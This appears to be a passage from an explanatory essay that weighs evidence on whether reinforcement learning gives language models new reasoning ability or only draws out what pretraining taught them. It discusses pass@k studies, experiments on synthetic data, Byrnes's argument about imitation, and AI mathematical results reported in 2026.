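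The improvement in the larger models needs another explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest that updating only uncertain tokens keeps the model exploring different approaches, since entropy stayed higher during training. The 32B model also wrote longer answers, averaging 7,227 tokens instead of 5,849, which may account for some of the gain. There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems, so the researchers first trained it on 10,000 correct solutions by a Qwen model. It then did better when updated on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, but both versions scored so low that the researchers call the result less convincing.

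Later work suggests that high-entropy tokens are not uniformly useful, since high entropy can reflect confusion as well as a real choice between approaches. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) classed about a quarter of tokens as high-entropy. It found that tokens with very high entropy were more common in wrong attempts, while low-entropy tokens had nearly the same entropy distribution in right and wrong ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found higher entropy in failed attempts, across six training objectives and two model sizes, but a model's overall entropy was not a consistent guide to its performance.

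Dropping tokens also has risks. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which compares tokens by how widely the model spreads its attention, warns that training on only a selected group can sharply shorten answers or make reasoning unstable. It tests a gentler reweighting instead. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps all tokens but constrains them differently, so that the model retains what it knew.

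Pretraining mostly determines which tokens are uncertain. Of the positions in the top fifth by uncertainty for the 14B base model, more than 86% were still in the top fifth after 1,360 steps of reinforcement learning. The training mainly changed which tokens the model chose where it was already uncertain. It can't make a choice more likely this way if the base model never samples it.

### Byrnes on imitation

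In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why an AI system's output forms part of a skilful plan. For language models, Byrnes attributes this "99%" to the fact that people would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. Byrnes argues that pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that sees "a" come next in some context learns to write "a" there, whereas a person who watches someone else act does not automatically do the same.

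The 99% figure comes from a partly invented example. A model's probability of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pretraining contributes 156 bits, preference training 3 and verifiable rewards 5.

In February 2026 Byrnes extended the argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). An AI system can do impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do. Byrnes argues that models that rely on imitation will never get far beyond the human-written data, and that only the pursuit of goals could take a system arbitrarily far. He rejects Yudkowsky's argument that predictors are not imitators.

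One commenter objected that people invented writing, so a perfect imitator of people would also invent things that were not in its data. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, without learning the general process that person used to understand it. If millions of models were sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would compound. Byrnes argues that this decision would have to depend on whether an idea achieves a goal, which is no longer imitation.

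Byrnes's division understates what models can learn from predicting text. Some models beat neuroscientists on BrainBench, and they can't have learned to do that only by copying the experts' judgement. But Byrnes's case is stronger for long chains of new ideas, because text prediction rewards them only if someone has already written down what they lead to.

*LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, July 2026) guesses that even if reinforcement learning took half the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information and a similar share of the parameter changes. Commenters answered that these quantities are poor guides to ability. They argued that a successful attempt changes the parameters through every token in it, however few bits the reward carried. Their best reply is that a small change can matter a lot. A mathematical discovery often needs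 only a small new idea that rearranges familiar ones, and a program for learning from rewards fits in about 500 lines of code.

Counting bits of probability has the same weakness. Suppose pretraining raised the chance that a model writes some proof from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹², and reinforcement learning raised it to near certainty. Pretraining would get credit for 88% of the bits, mostly for making the output readable mathematics, even if the decisive idea had never occurred to anyone. A model can therefore reason beyond the authors even when pretraining gets most of the credit.

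Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice, and that a model can use some new ideas while its written reasoning stays readable. But he considers it an open question whether checkable rewards alone could take a model arbitrarily far from human ideas. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, surpassed centuries of human knowledge in runs of up to 72 hours, and Byrnes saw nothing comparable in language models as of July 2026. A commenter warned against using Go as the standard, because it has properties that many other fields lack. There is a separate dispute about whether reinforcement learning has already given language models abilities that their base models lacked.

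## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

If a base model can solve a problem once in a few hundred attempts, it already learned the ability from text prediction, and reinforcement learning only makes it reliable. If the model never solves the problem until after reinforcement learning, at least part of the ability came from the reward. So what base models can do with many attempts determines how much of the pressure toward better reasoning we can attribute to text prediction.

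Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

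### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. On mathematics, they tested the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and versions of them that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. The six benchmarks included GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva and the 2024 AIME. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on some benchmarks and up to 1,024 on others, including the AIME.

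The trained models did better at k = 1, but as k grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model at k = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures, although most of the models in those tests had already received some further training before reinforcement learning.

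The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, and all 19 were among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what a trained model can do.

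They contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns to predict solutions written by a stronger model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems at every k after training on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Here text prediction added an ability that reinforcement learning had not, but the text came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

Some studies support Yue and colleagues' findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual questions and found that the gap between models before and after reinforcement learning narrowed as the number of attempts, k, approached 256. This fits the evidence that a reward can't teach a model a fact it never produces.

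Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much of a solution reinforcement learning has to change. Training had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%.

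The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps, but reinforcement learning had supplied information about which choices to make at the later points of disagreement. The base model scored 18.4% with the trained model's choices at those points and 14.7% with its own first choices.

### Lucky guesses

When a model gets many attempts at each problem (a large k), it can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Code that has to pass many tests is much harder to guess.

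Yue and colleagues read the base model's successful solutions to some of the hardest problems to see whether the reasoning was valid. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time had at least one valid solution. On the AIME, 5 of 6 such problems did, excluding one unclear case. Luck alone explains few of the solved problems they checked, but they checked only a small number.

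Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used another model to check far more solutions. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model again caught up when only answers were checked, but the trained model stayed well ahead under the stricter rule on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to k = 1,024.

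The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. But the trained model had little advantage on two easier sets, and none on Minerva. The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and it had to reject incomplete reasoning, so a base model that skipped steps could fail on a problem it had solved.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts. A threshold of 1% would exclude most AIME problems solved by random guessing, since each guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. It would also exclude real but very rare solutions, which are the ones in dispute.

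### Longer training and more attempts

The run in the table lasted 450 steps, and a longer one might have found new solutions. *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. But *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported that progress with ProRL's method levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and that mathematics scores then fell.

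Liu, Lu and colleagues continued training the model from that point with 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16, and its scores rose again. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 gives it a success to learn from only 1.6% of the time, while a group of 512 does so 40% of the time, though the larger group requires 32 times as much computation per problem.

This is good evidence that the plateau came partly from the method, but weaker evidence of new ability, because average scores can also rise when the trained model more often solves problems that the base model already solves sometimes.

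*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the narrowing is caused by training on worked solutions, which developers often do before reinforcement learning. The researchers pretrained a model with a billion parameters and applied both kinds of training to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from such early copies failed. Reinforcement learning alone also raised pass@32, but when it followed training on worked solutions, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell.

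This can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, who found narrowing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. An increase at k = 32 also doesn't show whether the base model would catch up at k = 256 or 1,024.

### Experiments with known training data

Outsiders don't know exactly what text most released base models were trained on, so a skill that appears after reinforcement learning may already have been in that text. Several teams have avoided this problem by training small models on artificial data.

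Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 steps. A program checked every step of the models' solutions, which ruled out lucky answers. On problems of 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it could raise both, with gains of up to 42 points in pass@128, when the training problems had 11 to 14 steps, a length the base model occasionally solved.

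Pretraining still had to supply the basic skills. The researchers also tested problems set in an unfamiliar kind of story. When such stories made up at most 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skills over. At 1%, it succeeded even on 20-step problems, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two steps. They then added mid-training, a stage of ordinary text prediction on data closer to the target problems. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

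A model can also invent steps that its pretraining data never contained. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model on rules for replacing strings of letters. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can be reduced to "bc" and then to "a". The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit.

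During reinforcement learning, the model began to combine several steps into one, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and it reused these shortcuts on new problems. The pretrained model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none in the two hardest groups. The trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar gain on simplifying logic circuits.

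The shortcuts were new, but the token limit made them necessary. With a higher limit, the pretrained model might have reached some of the same answers without shortcuts. Training the model to predict its own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning and produced many more invalid shortcuts.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, November 2026) tested when rewards can teach a model to combine skills. One skill was moving the first digit of a five-digit number to the end, and the other was adding three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four of these operations in sequence. The table shows the results for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

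| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6%, then 45% | 18%, then 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75%, then 99% | 89%, then 100% |

In the first row, the model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it never earned a reward. A Gemma model with the same preparation improved to an average of 48%. Before training began, it had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to improve.

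Experiments with larger models also suggest that the starting point matters. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then added a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond each model's limit, ran more reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models. This gain can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the teacher's solutions made success possible.

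Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found a gain without a teacher on questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the starting model 77. But the trained model solved only five questions that the starting model had missed and lost one it had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

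The newest results therefore suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brings out ability on problems like those in the pretraining data, but can extend it on somewhat harder problems if the model already solves them occasionally.

Bringing out small abilities can also produce a large new one. Suppose a proof depends on 20 choices, and a base model trained only on text prediction makes each one correctly 10% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is one in 100 quintillion, too low for any feasible number of attempts to succeed. If reinforcement learning on shorter proofs raises its accuracy on each choice to 90%, the chance rises to 12%, which is high enough to find the proof in practice.

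### Longer reasoning or better reasoning

Reinforcement learning usually makes models write more before they answer, which can raise scores even if each token is no more useful than before. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems before training. After training, it solves 30% with reasoning of the same length and 70% with reasoning ten times as long. Of the 50 points gained, 10 come from better reasoning per token and 40 from longer reasoning.

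Ord used this kind of comparison on published scores and concluded that most of the recent gain came from longer reasoning. This fits his estimate that reinforcement learning needs a far larger increase in computation than longer answers do to produce the same gain. The split also affects costs, because developers pay for training once but for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

One objection is that a base model may not be able to use the extra length. In the AIME experiment with substituted tokens, Zhang and colleagues allowed every model 8,192 tokens, but the base model used an average of 3,248 and the trained model 6,504. Substituting 4% of the tokens lengthened the base model's answers to 6,217 tokens and nearly doubled its score. The researchers also gave the base model more computation by resampling parts of its answers to favour those to which it assigned high probability,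 but this brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Training taught the model to use a longer answer, so some of the gain credited to length came from training.

The split also depends on the length chosen for the comparison, because a trained model that has to stop before it finishes seems to reason worse per token than it does.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows what more pretraining could do for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Its training used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini, released a month earlier, solved 87%. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 63% correctly and o3-mini 15%.

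More pretraining improved reasoning and knowledge, but reinforcement learning and written reasoning helped far more on competition mathematics. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, because o3-mini also started from a pretrained model.

OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5. Ord takes this as evidence that the practical value of each tenfold increase in pretraining has fallen, perhaps because developers had already used the best text, such as books. He accepts that the loss may still be falling as the scaling laws predict. Others argue that developers held back because very large models were too expensive to run for customers. Ord considers that expense part of the reason pretraining slowed.

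### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems now go well beyond competition problems. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle for decades.

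In August, Anthropic announced progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these points lie where the hypothesis predicts, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Claude also produced a version of its proof that a computer can check. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

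These models reasoned beyond existing human work, because nobody had written the proofs for them to learn. By contrast, the novelty of Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem lay in checking a proof that people already had. Anthropic itself distinguishes that project from its work on the Riemann hypothesis, which included new mathematics.

However, we can't tell from the results which stage of training produced the ability. Anthropic does not appear to have published how it trained the model behind the August result, including how much reinforcement learning it used and on which problems. No one seems to have published a test of the base model on the same task either.

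Such a test would take a lot of computation. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the August result took 31 million tokens of output and a day and a half, with Claude coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Giving a base model 1,024 attempts on that scale would take about 32 billion tokens, compared with about 17 million for 1,024 maximum-length attempts in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. A base model might also fail because it had never learned to coordinate other copies, even if it could find the mathematical idea.

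Even if the base model succeeded, the source of its ability would be uncertain. Developers now pretrain models on reasoning written by earlier models, some of which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. An ability that one model learned from rewards can therefore pass to the next through text prediction.

Training data may also include people's unpublished work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had already made significant progress on the problem with the help of language models, including OpenAI's Codex. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Buckmaster had asked OpenAI employees whether their model was trained on those sessions or had access to them. If a model was trained on such work or had access to it, its proof could contain steps from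 that work that look new to anyone who hasn't read it.

Proof checkers make it even harder to identify the source. Developers can use them to reward proofs during training, and a model can also use one while working on a problem, discarding attempts that fail and building on those that pass. The finished proof would look the same either way.
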